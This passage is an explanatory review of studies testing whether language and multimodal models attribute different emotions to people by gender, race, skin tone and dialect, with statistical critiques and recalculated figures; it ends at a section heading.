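Herbert and colleagues asked the model which emotions the person in a caption was most likely to feel, without asking it to play that person. The model could choose several emotions from a list of 26. The researchers tested six models on their 1,000 captions: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct, TinyLLaMA, DeepSeek and a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.3.

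For each model and emotion, they used a chi-square test to compare the counts for men and women. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if gender made no difference. They treated a p-value below 0.05 as significant. In their results, three of the six models had a significant gender bias for at least one emotion, although they concluded that most did. The three were GPT-4o-mini (doubt or confusion), Mistral (pleasure) and LLaMA (anticipation and sensitivity). GPT-5-mini showed no significant difference on any emotion.

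Even for those three models, the evidence is weak, because the researchers ran so many tests. Six models and 26 emotions make 156 combinations, but DeepSeek never used "sensitivity", which leaves 155 tests. If gender made no difference anywhere and the test's assumptions held, about eight of them (5 per cent) would still give p-values below 0.05 by chance, and only four did.

The same problem affects the verdict on each model. With 26 independent tests, an unbiased model has a 74 per cent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁶). A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.002, which raises the required chi-square value from 3.8 to about 9.6. The largest value in the study was 8.36, so none of the four differences remains significant. Herbert and colleagues did not make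 this correction, which is a new calculation from their published figures.

This does not show that the models are unbiased, because the chi-square test does not suit the experiment. It treats the 1,000 captions about men and the 1,000 about women as unrelated, but they are the same captions with a few words changed. Suppose a model labels 20 of the men and 10 of the women as angry. The chi-square value is about 3.4, which is not statistically significant. But suppose the difference comes from ten captions that lost the label "anger" when "man" became "woman", while no caption gained it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten would go the same way only about 1 time in 500. McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs that changed, would detect this difference.

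Counts this small are realistic for anger. Herbert and colleagues retrained Mistral in two ways, and the two versions used "anger" for only 20 and 17 out of 1,000 gender-neutral captions. So the study could easily have missed a twofold difference in anger. A test of whether models associate men with anger and women with sadness should use events that often cause those emotions, as ISEAR does.

### Giving the observer an identity

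Researchers can also state an identity for the person judging the emotion. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave one identity to the model, as the observer, and another to the person in a short account, such as one of repeated job rejections. The model then rated how strongly that person felt a named emotion, from 0 to 100.

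The researchers tested Llama-3.1 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-7B on 6,050 accounts covering 12 emotions. They used every possible pairing within each of three categories, which contained 18 racial or ethnic labels, 21 nationalities and five religions. For each pairing, they averaged the ratings over all the accounts, then standardised these averages by subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the pairings differ from one another. The gap is the mean for pairs from the same group minus the mean for pairs from different groups, so a positive gap means that the model attributes stronger feelings to people who share the observer's group.

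Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gaps, at 1.73 for race, 2.40 for nationality and 1.97 for religion. Its White observers gave the highest ratings overall and its Black observers gave the lowest. Asian experiencers received the lowest ratings. The larger Llama-3.1-70B had smaller gaps, at 0.66 for race and 0.33 for nationality, and its gap for religion was slightly negative.

Because the gap is standardised, it conceals how many points are at stake. Multiplying it by the standard deviation recovers them, as in this calculation for Llama-3.1-8B and race:

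| Prompt | Standardised gap | Standard deviation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple persona, first-person account | 1.73 | 15.4 | 27 |
| Persona with a strict instruction to stay in role | 2.18 | 23.7 | 52 |
| Emotion added to the account ("I felt sad when...") | 1.41 | 11.1 | 16 |
| Account rewritten in the third person | 1.62 | 7.8 | 13 |

The standardised gap is nearly the same for the first-person and third-person accounts, but the difference in points is twice as large in the first-person accounts. The strict persona almost doubles the gap, so a few words of instruction can affect the result as much as the identities being tested.

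Each account came from one person whose feeling had one actual strength, so when the model's ratings change with the labels, they cannot all be right. The study does not measure empathy in the model, and its results concern small open models from 2024. But they do show a gap in tests that change only the user's identity. If a company gives its assistant a persona with a race or nationality, such tests could miss an effect that depends on both the persona and the user.

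### Tests of newer models

AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) ran a more recent persona test on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*. They told each model to pretend to be one of 12 people, such as a 25-year-old Black male, who varied by race (three options), gender (two) and age (two). They then showed it 300 false and 300 true news headlines. In one condition the model saw only the headline, and in another they also told it whether the headline was true. The model described its reaction on six scales, choosing for instance between "calm", "neutral" and "angry".

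The researchers took several precautions that the earlier studies lacked. A model can favour whichever option comes first, so they ran each prompt six times, once for each possible order of the options, and kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. They accounted for the repeated use of each headline when estimating uncertainty. They also corrected for multiple tests, and 276 of the 281 significant differences between groups remained significant.

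The most consistent difference was racial. In 82 of the 84 significant comparisons between Black and White personas, the models gave the Black persona the more negative reaction. Both exceptions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, on headlines that the prompt had labelled false. All 84 differences remained significant after the main correction, and 75 after a stricter one.

They report these differences as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Across the models, the median odds ratio for a better rating was 0.68 without the truth label and 0.61 with it. Some of the largest differences concerned anger. On headlines labelled false, the odds ratio for a rating better than "angry" was 0.14 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.09 for Nemotron. A ratio of 0.09 means that if half of the White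 persona's ratings were better than "angry", only about 8 per cent of the Black persona's would be.

A possible justification is that Black readers have more reason to be upset by news about racism or policing. To check this, the researchers had two people identify the headlines about race, immigration or policing, and they found 42. The difference was almost the same on the other 558, with a median odds ratio of 0.59 against 0.61. This suggests a general association between Black people and negative feelings rather than a reaction to particular news.

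The results for gender differ from the pattern of angry men and sad women. On false headlines without a label, GPT-5.4 mini portrayed women as both unhappier and angrier than men. Nemotron portrayed women as less angry on true headlines. The change may be partly due to the method. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked for one main emotion, so each answer of sadness ruled out anger. With separate scales, the same persona can score high on both.

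All four are small, inexpensive models, and larger ones from the same companies may behave differently. The analysis also estimates the effects of race, gender and age separately, so it cannot show whether the models treat Black women differently from what the separate effects of race and gender would predict.

### First person or third person

A persona prompt is partly a request for a stereotype. A model told to stay true to the characteristics of a woman could seem to be ignoring that instruction if it gave the same answer as it would for a man. Results from these prompts are good evidence of what a model associates with a group, and they matter directly for products that use personas. They are weaker evidence of how the model would treat a woman who mentions her gender while asking for help, because she has not asked it to imitate anyone.

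Describing the person from outside is closer to that situation, but the effect may be smaller. Herbert and colleagues found much smaller differences than Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did, but they also used newer models, different events and a different answer format, so it's unclear which change was responsible. The cleanest test would run both versions on the same model and events, and add a third in which the user states their own identity.

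### One label, several labels or free text

The answer format determines which differences a test can find. If a model must choose one emotion, a slight change in its preference can turn "anger" into "sadness", so the test is sensitive but can exaggerate the change. If the model can choose several, it may choose both words for both identities, and the test will miss a change in emphasis. GPT-5-mini chose about 4.6 labels per caption, and TinyLLaMA about 12 of the 26. Asking the model to rate each emotion avoids both problems.

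A fixed list makes answers easy to compare but excludes words that the tester did not anticipate. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues let models answer freely, the models used "hysteria" only for women and "bravado" only for men. Longer writing can reveal more. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examined persuasive messages by 13 models and found more emotional language for female recipients and more direct language for male ones.

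A story with two characters lets the tester compare them in a single answer. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) gave six multimodal models pictures and outlines for stories about a man and a woman. In a preliminary test, descriptions of the two genders differed more when they appeared together than when each appeared alone. Five of the six models used more emotion words for the woman, but Gemini 2.0 Flash used more for the man, so testers can't assume that every model follows the stereotype of women as more emotional.

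### Refusals and discarded answers

Some models decline to say what a person would feel, and they may do so more often for some groups. In *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025), four models answered ISEAR questions as people of 110 nationalities. Llama3.2-3B refused 6.0 per cent of the time for Asia-Pacific personas and 3.3 per cent for Latin American and Caribbean ones, while GPT-4o-mini never refused. When given a North Korean persona, Llama3.2-3B refused to name the emotion in an account of joy at a father coming home after a long illness.

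Refusals can also distort the comparison of emotions. Suppose a model refuses to answer for women when the event involves an insult, but answers "anger" for men. If the tester deletes the refusals, the insults remain only in the men's results, and this alone will make women seem less angry. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues discarded about 6 per cent of their answers, although many of these were too long. AlDahoul and colleagues excluded answers that depended on the order of the options, which creates a similar risk. A tester should report missing answers separately for each group and compare emotions only on events where the model answered for both.

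### When stating the identity distorts the test

Many tests insert a group's name into a fixed sentence, or template. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) did this with six racial groups and asked models to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Strangely, many models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative more often than average, and some of these errors resembled those for African Americans.

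The researchers doubt that the models are really prejudiced against White people. People writing in English often mention when someone is Black but seldom when someone is White, so a phrase such as "a White cartoonist" is unusual in the text models learn from. The models may be reacting to the unusual phrasing. This remains a hypothesis, because a proper test would require training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race equally often.

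If the hypothesis is right, templates could hide bias against other groups by making the White comparison group look worse. The hypothesis would not easily explain the results of AlDahoul and colleagues, in which models gave White personas more positive reactions.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version that mentions no race. This version is better treated as a third condition than as a neutral standard, because a model's answers may still reflect an assumed identity or a typical outlook. Tak (2025) reports in *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* that GPT-4's and Gemini 2.0's interpretations of events resembled those of an agreeable person with little power and low life satisfaction.

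### Names and other indirect cues

Using names to signal identity avoids the unnatural phrasing of stating it outright. Recent tests that use names often find little effect, though neither of the two described here measured emotion. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 14 models gave descriptions of people nearly the same average ratings, 4.22 and 4.21, when researchers swapped the names and pronouns. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

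A model may also fail to connect a name with a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race through a direct statement, a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 per cent of the time from a direct statement but only 9 to 36 per cent from a name, depending on the list of names.

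The choice of cue could reverse the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users received the higher figure or more frequent "yes" with one cue, and White users did with another. The result from a single cue would have differed in direction from the result for the majority of cues 32 per cent of the time for race and 23 per cent of the time for gender.

Emotion tests could have the same problem, so testers should use several cues and report the results for each one separately. They should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, which group the person probably belongs to. If the model does not identify "Tyrone" as probably Black, an unchanged emotion label is weak evidence of how it would treat a user who says he is Black.

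## Testing for race with faces and skin tone

Matched-pair tests are harder to build with photographs than with text. A tester can change "Daniel" to "Anna" and leave the rest of a message alone, but photographs of two people differ in many ways besides race. One person may have heavier brows or a wider smile, or be better lit.

### Basketball players and commercial software

An early test dealt with this by comparing people who smiled about equally. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) examined how two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, scored photographs of Black and White professional basketball players. Rhue explains in The Conversation that the 400 photographs were portraits from the NBA's 2016–17 season. The players were all men of similar age and athleticism, wore similar clothes and looked straight at the camera.

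On average, Face++ scored the Black players twice as angry as the White players, and Microsoft's service scored them three times as contemptuous. Rhue then compared players with similar smiles, in case the Black players had smiled less, and still found differences. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White, nearly the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But it rated Collison's expression as 39.2 per cent happy and 27 per cent angry, and Hayward's as 59.7 per cent happy and 0.13 per cent angry. Microsoft's service rated Collison 93 per cent happy and Hayward 98 per cent happy, but detected a little contempt only in Collison's face.

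Face++ scored Black players as angrier regardless of how much they smiled. With Microsoft's service, the racial difference in contempt scores appeared when expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as smiles widened, which is consistent with a system relying on prior expectations when the evidence is weak.

Matching players by their smiles doesn't rule out other differences in expression, since two men with the same smile can hold their brows differently. Software that misjudges anger may also misjudge smiles. If it underrated Black players' smiles, they were matched with White players who were smiling less, and the gap in anger scores between players who smiled equally would be larger than the one measured. If it overrated those smiles, the gap would be smaller. The study shows that players with similar smiles received different anger scores, but not which scores were right, because nobody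 recorded what the players felt.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Microsoft decided in June 2022 to drop emotion detection from its facial recognition software, according to Smith Brain Trust's *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022), an article from Rhue's business school. The article mentions no such change at Face++.

### The same event with different faces

Rhue tested how software reads facial expressions. Researchers can also use a face as the identity cue in emotion attribution, by asking a multimodal model what the person in a photograph would feel after some event. *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. The study took 2,100 events from the ISEAR survey, 300 for each of its seven emotions, after replacing two that mentioned race. It paired every event with 400 portraits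 from the Chicago Face Database, all with neutral expressions. They showed 50 women and 50 men from each of four self-reported racial groups: Asian, Black, Latin and White.

The study tested four open multimodal models, Llama 3.2-Vision-11B, Gemma 3-12B, LLaVA-13B and MiniCPM-V-8B, and gave them the person's race in three ways. The text version named a group, such as "an Asian Female", and showed no picture. The image version showed a portrait and asked what that person would feel. The combined version showed the portrait and added a sentence stating the person's race and gender. Each version had three phrasings, each asking for a single emotion. The text version had eight labels instead of 400 portraits, so the researchers ran each label 50 times per event to get the same number of answers. The study's 30.24 million prompts yielded about 28.9 million usable answers.

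In all three versions, the models attributed anger most often to Black people. In the text version, they attributed shame most often to Asian people and guilt most often to White people. With faces alone, they still attributed guilt most often to White people, but the difference in shame between Asian and White people was no longer significant.

The models followed the familiar gender pattern, attributing anger and frustration more often to men and fear more often to women. They also attributed sadness more often to women, except to Black women in the text version. The researchers mention the stereotype of the angry Black woman, but when given only faces, the models did not attribute anger to Black women and Latin women at significantly different rates.

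These results combine four models that behaved differently. With text labels, Llama attributed frustration, fear and anger to Black people more often than to other groups, while Gemma did so mainly with betrayal and fear.

### Turning the counts into rates

The main text of the study reports that, with text labels, the models attributed anger to Black people 34,300 times and to Asian people 24,600 times. Each racial group was tested with 100 portraits or repeated labels, 2,100 events, four models and three phrasings, which makes 2.52 million prompts per version. The rates of anger would then be only 1.4 per cent for Black people and 1.0 per cent for Asian people.

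However, the counts cannot be plain totals, because the main text reports 24,800 "shame" answers for Asian people across all four models, while the appendix reports about 70,000 for Llama alone.

The appendix reports chi-square values but no effect sizes. Fortunately, the values contain enough information to recover the counts. When two groups have the same number of prompts and the models attribute an emotion to them a and b times, a simple form of the test gives

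χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Each emotion has six published values, one for each pair of the four racial groups, but only four unknown counts, one for each group. For anger, shame and guilt in the text version, a single set of counts reproduces all six values. The table shows these newly calculated counts and each count's share of the 2.52 million prompts.

| Text label only | Black | Latin | White | Asian |
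|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 273,600 (10.9%) | 243,000 (9.6%) | 213,750 (8.5%) | 200,700 (8.0%) |
| Shame | 115,200 (4.6%) | 134,550 (5.3%) | 113,850 (4.5%) | 144,000 (5.7%) |
| Guilt | 84,150 (3.3%) | 95,850 (3.8%) | 130,500 (5.2%) | 100,350 (4.0%) |

If the same 1,000 events happened to a Black person and an Asian person, the models would attribute anger to the Black person about 109 times and to the Asian person about 80 times. The difference is consistent but modest, far smaller than the fivefold gap between men and women in Llama2-70b's answers to persona prompts.

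The same method gives the anger rates for the other two versions:

| How the model learned the person's race | Anger, Black | Anger, Asian | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text label | 10.9% | 8.0% | 2.9 | 1.36 |
| Face and text label | 8.6% | 6.8% | 1.8 | 1.26 |
| Face alone | 9.3% | 8.2% | 1.1 | 1.13 |

### Why repeated prompts exaggerate the evidence

Nearly every difference in the study is statistically significant, including 47 of the 48 comparisons between races in the text version. That significance is weaker evidence than it seems, because running the same prompt 50 times does not provide 50 independent pieces of evidence.

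Suppose a model attributes anger to a Black person in 7 of 10 events and to an Asian person in 4. The formula gives a chi-square value of 0.8, well below the 3.8 needed for significance. If the tester runs every prompt 50 times and gets the same answers, the counts become 350 and 200 and the value rises to 41. The difference now appears highly significant, but the tester still knows only how the model responds to ten events.

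Something like this seems to have happened here. All the recovered counts in the table are exact multiples of 450, and therefore of 50, which is hard to explain unless the repetitions produced identical answers. Dividing a chi-square value by 50 removes the inflation. For the difference in anger between Black and Asian people, the value falls from 11,205 to 224, which is still far above the significance threshold. Even dividing by 450 leaves 25. For the difference in shame between Black and White people, the value falls from 8.0 (p = 0.005) to 0.16, which is below the threshold.

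In the image version, each portrait appears in 25,200 prompts, so one person whose resting face looks stern can shift thousands of answers. To find out whether the result would hold for other faces, a tester should calculate an anger rate for each portrait and compare the 100 rates for one group with the 100 for another.

The chi-square values for disgust also need checking because they are identical in the text and image versions, which suggests a copying error. The researchers' claim that models associate White people with disgust is therefore less secure than their results for anger.

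For both Gemma and Llama, the refusals divide among Black, Asian, Latin and White people in shares of 40, 30, 18 and 12 per cent, to within about one answer, in all three versions. Real counts would almost never agree so exactly, so it looks as if someone divided the totals by a formula. Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that all four models refused most often for Black people, but the refusals need to be recounted to check this. The distribution matters because the models refused about 4.9 per cent of the prompts in the image version. If those refusals were concentrated on one group, they could easily create or hide a gap of 1.1 points.

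### Why labels had more effect than faces

The gap in anger was largest when the model was given only a label and smallest when it was given only a face. When asked to identify the race of the person in a portrait from the four groups, the models were right 77 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models can infer race from a face but largely don't use it when judging emotion unless the prompt mentions race.

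Mistakes about race explain part of the difference. Suppose a model treated its guess exactly like a label, guessed correctly 77 per cent of the time and spread its errors evenly over the other three groups. The gap between two groups would shrink to 0.77 − 0.23/3, or 69 per cent, of its original size. That would reduce the gap in anger from 2.9 points to 2.0, but the measured gap was 1.1. If most of the errors involved Latin faces, mistakes would explain even less of the difference between Black and Asian people.

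The wording may explain some of the rest. The question in the text version is about what "a Black male" would feel, which invites a generalisation about a group, while the question in the image version is about one particular person. The combined version is also about one person, so comparing it with the image version gives a better estimate of the label's effect. Adding the label to the image increased the gap from 1.1 points to 1.8.

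A model can also use race without changing the emotion it names. Given a portrait of an Asian woman and text about a long separation from her family, LLaVA answered "sadness", as it might for anyone. But when it was asked to explain, its explanation was that the woman appeared to be of Asian descent and might have been separated from her family by deportation or migration, although the prompt had not mentioned race.

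Labels also had a stronger effect on judgements of politeness. In *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave four open multimodal models the same remarks with different speakers. When text identified the speaker as Black, the models were far more likely to call a remark "very offensive" or "not polite at all".

A system could pass a test that uses only photographs and still treat people differently when a user profile or caption states their race. Many products combine photographs with such text, so testers should include photographs alone, text alone, and both together.

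### Skin tone

People who share a racial label can have very different skin tones. To test for colourism, which is prejudice against darker skin within or between racial groups, Kamruzzaman and colleagues used software to sort the portraits into five shades. The Black portraits fell mainly into three shades, and the researchers compared 16 women and 16 men of each shade, using faces alone.

The models attributed anger most often to the darkest of the three skin tones and least often to the lightest, for both women and men. Based on counts recovered from the chi-square values, they attributed anger about 16 per cent more often to the darkest-skinned women than to the lightest-skinned women. The difference for men was about 7 per cent. The models also attributed sadness to women more often as skin tone became lighter.

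The study's weakness is that it uses few faces, which hundreds of thousands of answers per shade cannot make up for. Suppose the answer is anger 9 per cent of the time for 15 men of one shade, and 20 per cent of the time for a sixteenth who happens to look stern. He raises the average for that shade from 9 to 9.7 per cent, an increase of about 8 per cent. One unusual face could therefore produce a difference as large as the one between the darkest-skinned and lightest-skinned men. Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, because the women's difference is larger and anger falls steadily across the three shades for both sexes.

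A neutral face can still resemble an emotional expression. *The Expressive Triad* applied a classifier trained on emotional expressions to neutral faces. Its hypothesis, based on earlier research, was that men's faces would resemble anger more and women's would resemble fear more because of their structure, colour and texture. If the darker faces in a small sample also had lower brows, a model could appear to respond to skin tone when it was responding to the brows.

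The researchers also compared Asian, Latin and White people with the same skin tone. The models attributed anger most often to Latin faces, fear to White faces and shame to Asian faces, which suggests that they respond to more than skin tone. However, the results list two chi-square values for anger in Asian and White faces, 15.23 and 2.34, and only the larger is significant. Two other pairs have the same problem, so this comparison is weak evidence.

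Models can also encounter skin tone in text, because many emojis let users choose one. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) examined how four families of small open language models represent these emojis internally. Llama and Qwen associated emojis of people in various jobs more closely with positive emojis when the people had light skin than when they had dark skin, whereas Mistral did the reverse. The models also differed in how they split emojis into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Mistral needed five tokens for the dark skin-tone modifier but two for each of the other skin-tone modifiers. The study did not ask the models what the writer of a message felt. Testing that would require sending the same message with emojis of different skin tones and comparing the answers.

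### Misreading an expression and expecting a feeling

Tests with faces can reveal two kinds of racial difference, which people often confuse. A model may misread posed expressions more often for one group. This is an error in emotion recognition, and testers can count such errors because each pose has an intended emotion. A model may also expect different feelings from people of different races who have the same neutral expression. This is a difference in emotion attribution, and testers can't count it as an error in the same way because there is no correct answer to check against.

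In *From Bias to Balance* (2024), Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues ran the first kind of test. They showed GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and other models photographs from three collections of posed expressions and had them choose from a list of emotions. For each expression, the table gives the percentage of faces that the models labelled correctly.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
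| GPT-4o, angry faces | 57.8 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, angry faces | 44.4 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o, fearful faces | 16.3 | 57.5 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, fearful faces | 36.7 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o, neutral faces | 93.7 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, neutral faces | 97.4 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 95.6 |

Both models recognised posed anger best in Black faces and worst in Asian faces. This is not necessarily an advantage for Black people, because the figures measure recall, which would also be high if a model labelled Black faces angry too often.

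GPT-4o called 95.9 per cent of the neutral Black faces neutral, so it can have called at most 4.1 per cent of them angry. For White faces, the limit was 6.1 per cent. So there is no sign that GPT-4o often saw anger in Black people showing no expression. The table doesn't show whether it mistook Black people's fear, sadness or disgust for anger, which would require the full set of errors for each group.

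Low recall also does harm, because a system that misses half of the anger in Asian faces may ignore an Asian customer's complaint. The estimates for Asian people are rough, though, because the percentages suggest there were only about 45 angry Asian faces.

Overall accuracy is less useful for comparing racial groups. GPT-4o scored 81.1 per cent for Black faces and 77.1 per cent for White faces, but the groups did not show the same mix of expressions. In one collection, every Asian and Hispanic face was neutral. Neutral faces were among the easiest to label, so a group with more of them would score higher even if the model treated everyone alike. Averages by race can also hide differences by gender. In one collection, GPT-4o mistook anger for disgust 2.1 times as often in Black women as in White women.

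### Changing one feature at a time

Artificial faces can remove many of these problems. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used 18,000 images made with a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator. The generator made six versions of each random starting face, a woman and a man for each of three races (Asian, Black and White). The six were otherwise as alike as possible, including in clothing and background. Age, smile, lighting and head angle were then varied separately in each version. Human raters checked that the changes had worked and that the face still looked like the same person.

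The researchers tested CLIP, which converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings and measures how closely they match. For each face, they calculated

Δ = similarity to "a photo of a friendly person" − similarity to "a photo of a person"

and did the same with other adjectives. Subtracting the second term was important because some groups matched even the neutral phrase better than others did. A positive Δ means that adding the adjective improves the match.

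When Black women frowned, their faces had the lowest values of any group on seven of the eight scales. As they smiled more, several of their positive scores rose faster than any other group's. On competence, the least-smiling Black women scored lowest of all the groups and the most-smiling scored highest. A test of only smiling faces would therefore have given a different result from a test of only frowning faces. Looking at race or gender alone would also have missed the pattern.

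The experiment measured impressions such as warmth and competence, so it does not show that CLIP attributes more anger to Black women. It is useful for emotion testing mainly because of its method. Changing the smile altered CLIP's impressions more than changing the age did, and lighting mattered about as much as age. Switching to a different starting face of the same race and gender made the largest difference, which is another reason to distrust comparisons based on 16 people. When the researchers repeated the analysis on two collections of ordinary photographs, where expression and lighting varied freely, the distinctive results for Black women largely disappeared.

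Changing an artificial face from White to Black alters its shape as well as its colour, so these images can be used to test for the effect of race but not of skin tone alone. The images also differed slightly in brightness between the groups.

Testers who make their own images with an image generator may also get people of different ages or races when they ask for "an angry person" and "a happy person". *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* audited eight image generators and found that the demographics of the people pictured varied with the emotion in the prompt. Testers can avoid this by editing a single starting face, provided that people check the results.

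### Newer commercial models

No published test appears to have measured whether the leading commercial models of late 2026 attribute different emotions to people of different races in photographs. The closest evidence is about judgments of character, and comes from *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026), which reports 13 experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers showed the models pairs of computer-generated faces and asked, for example, which person was more competent. Both faces in a pair were versions of the same face, altered to look more or less competent or trustworthy to people.

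All four models tended to choose the face that people would choose, although such judgments have little or no basis in reality. This tendency was usually stronger in the three newer models than in GPT-4o. GPT-4o also made the expected choices when asked who was more likely to be a serial killer, and even which of two monkeys was more trustworthy.

These experiments did not compare races. The researchers note that language models are usually reluctant to endorse racial stereotypes openly, so a model might refuse to say which racial group is angrier but still judge a person by the shape of their face. If neutral faces in one group more often had features that people read as hostile, the model could attribute more anger to that group without using race.

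A test of a current model could combine the methods above. The tester could take artificial faces of different races with neutral or slightly ambiguous expressions and pair each with the same ISEAR events, both with and without a racial label. A second set could keep race the same and vary only the features that make a face look hostile. If the emotion the model chose changed with race but not with those features, the model would probably be relying on a racial association. If it changed with both, the tester would need to match the faces on those features before attributing the difference to race.

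## Testing for dialect and voice

People seldom tell a chatbot their race or gender, but the way they write or sound can reveal it. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has its own consistent grammar, and a message written in it suggests that the writer is Black. Many Black Americans do not use AAVE, and some people who use it are not Black, so testing how a system responds to dialect only approximates testing how it responds to race.

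### Anger in tweets from Los Angeles

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues tested emotion software on tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They scored 2.7 million tweets for "dialect density" by searching for features such as "ain't", a missing "is" ("She a nurse") and habitual "be" ("I be out every Friday"). They scaled each feature from 0 to 1 and averaged the results. They then sampled 875 tweets, about half with a density of at least 0.07.

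Twelve people, including four of the researchers, labelled the sample for seven emotions. Three were African American speakers of AAVE (the in-group), and the other nine did not speak it (the out-group). Only the in-group's labels counted for the AAVE-dense tweets, while both groups labelled the rest. The labels are observers' judgments, since nobody asked the writers what they had felt.

The labellers' dialect matters because outsiders can mistake play for hostility. "You're a fool", for example, is often banter among Black speakers. In-group labellers agreed with one another about anger more than out-group labellers did (0.71 against 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also reported every emotion, including anger, more often than the out-group did, except disgust in AAVE-dense tweets. But the out-group's labels depended more on whether a tweet contained the n-word,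 which AAVE speakers often use without hostility.

The study tested seven systems and compared false alarms for the four most accurate. SpanEmo and a version of RoBERTa are text classifiers, and Latimer is a GPT model with further training on folk tales and oral histories. The study gives separate anger rates only for SpanEmo: 60 per cent on AAVE-dense tweets and 25 per cent on other tweets. The other rates in the last two columns are new estimates that assume the same mix of non-angry tweets that SpanEmo's figures imply.

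| Model | False alarms for anger, all tweets | AAVE rate ÷ other rate | Other tweets | AAVE-dense tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 | 25% | 60% |
| RoBERTa | 15% | 2.3 | about 10% | about 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 | about 7% | about 21% |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 | about 7% | about 18% |

GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in AAVE-dense tweets. Neither problem would have been visible in its overall scores, since its average precision across all emotions was 57 per cent on AAVE-dense tweets and 55 per cent on the whole sample.

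SpanEmo's rates are high partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present whenever its score reached 0.05. A stricter threshold would lower both rates and might change the ratio. The number of labellers also differed, with one or two people labelling each AAVE-dense tweet and an average of 3.4 labelling each of the others. Having more labellers makes it more likely that someone sees anger, which could make false alarms look rarer on the other tweets. The in-group's greater readiness to report anger would work in the opposite direction.

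### What can trigger the label

Dorn and colleagues give "We was at some random-ass bar" as an example of AAVE. The writer means that the bar was nowhere in particular, and nothing in the sentence suggests anger. But of the dialect features, "-ass" had the strongest overall link to the models' emotion labels, and the models' anger labels depended more on every dialect feature than the in-group's did. A model that interprets "ass" as an insult could predict anger here, although the study does not report how any model labeled this sentence.

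One tweet in the researchers' prompts is harder to judge: "She ain't ya girl tonight, that bitch a groupie". They chose their examples from tweets that the authors who did not speak AAVE had misunderstood. This one is labeled as strong disgust and slight sadness, without anger. But in the explanation, AAVE-speaking authors mention an undercurrent of anger and rule out sadness. Even people who know the dialect may struggle to fit such a message into a short list of emotions.

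The measure of dialect density counts "-ass" and the n-word, so the AAVE-dense tweets contain more profanity by design. The false alarms show how the models perform on real tweets, but not how much of the error comes from grammar alone.

### Predicted anger by neighbourhood

The researchers also compared the models' predictions with census data for Los Angeles neighbourhoods. Across models, predicted anger had a median correlation of 0.27 with the share of African American residents and −0.51 with the share of White residents. For joy, the figures were −0.10 and 0.27. The researchers left out GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, which had processed only 2,500 tweets each.

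A correlation of 0.27 is modest, and because nobody labelled all 2.7 million tweets, it could partly reflect real differences in what people wrote. But false alarms alone could produce such a correlation. Suppose that 20 per cent of tweets are angry in each of two neighbourhoods, and SpanEmo detects 91 per cent of them in both. If 10 per cent of the non-angry tweets are AAVE-dense in the first neighbourhood and 40 per cent in the second, SpanEmo would label 41 per cent of all tweets angry in the first and 49 per cent in the second, and a map of public mood would show a difference that did not exist.

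### Matching the feeling as well as the words

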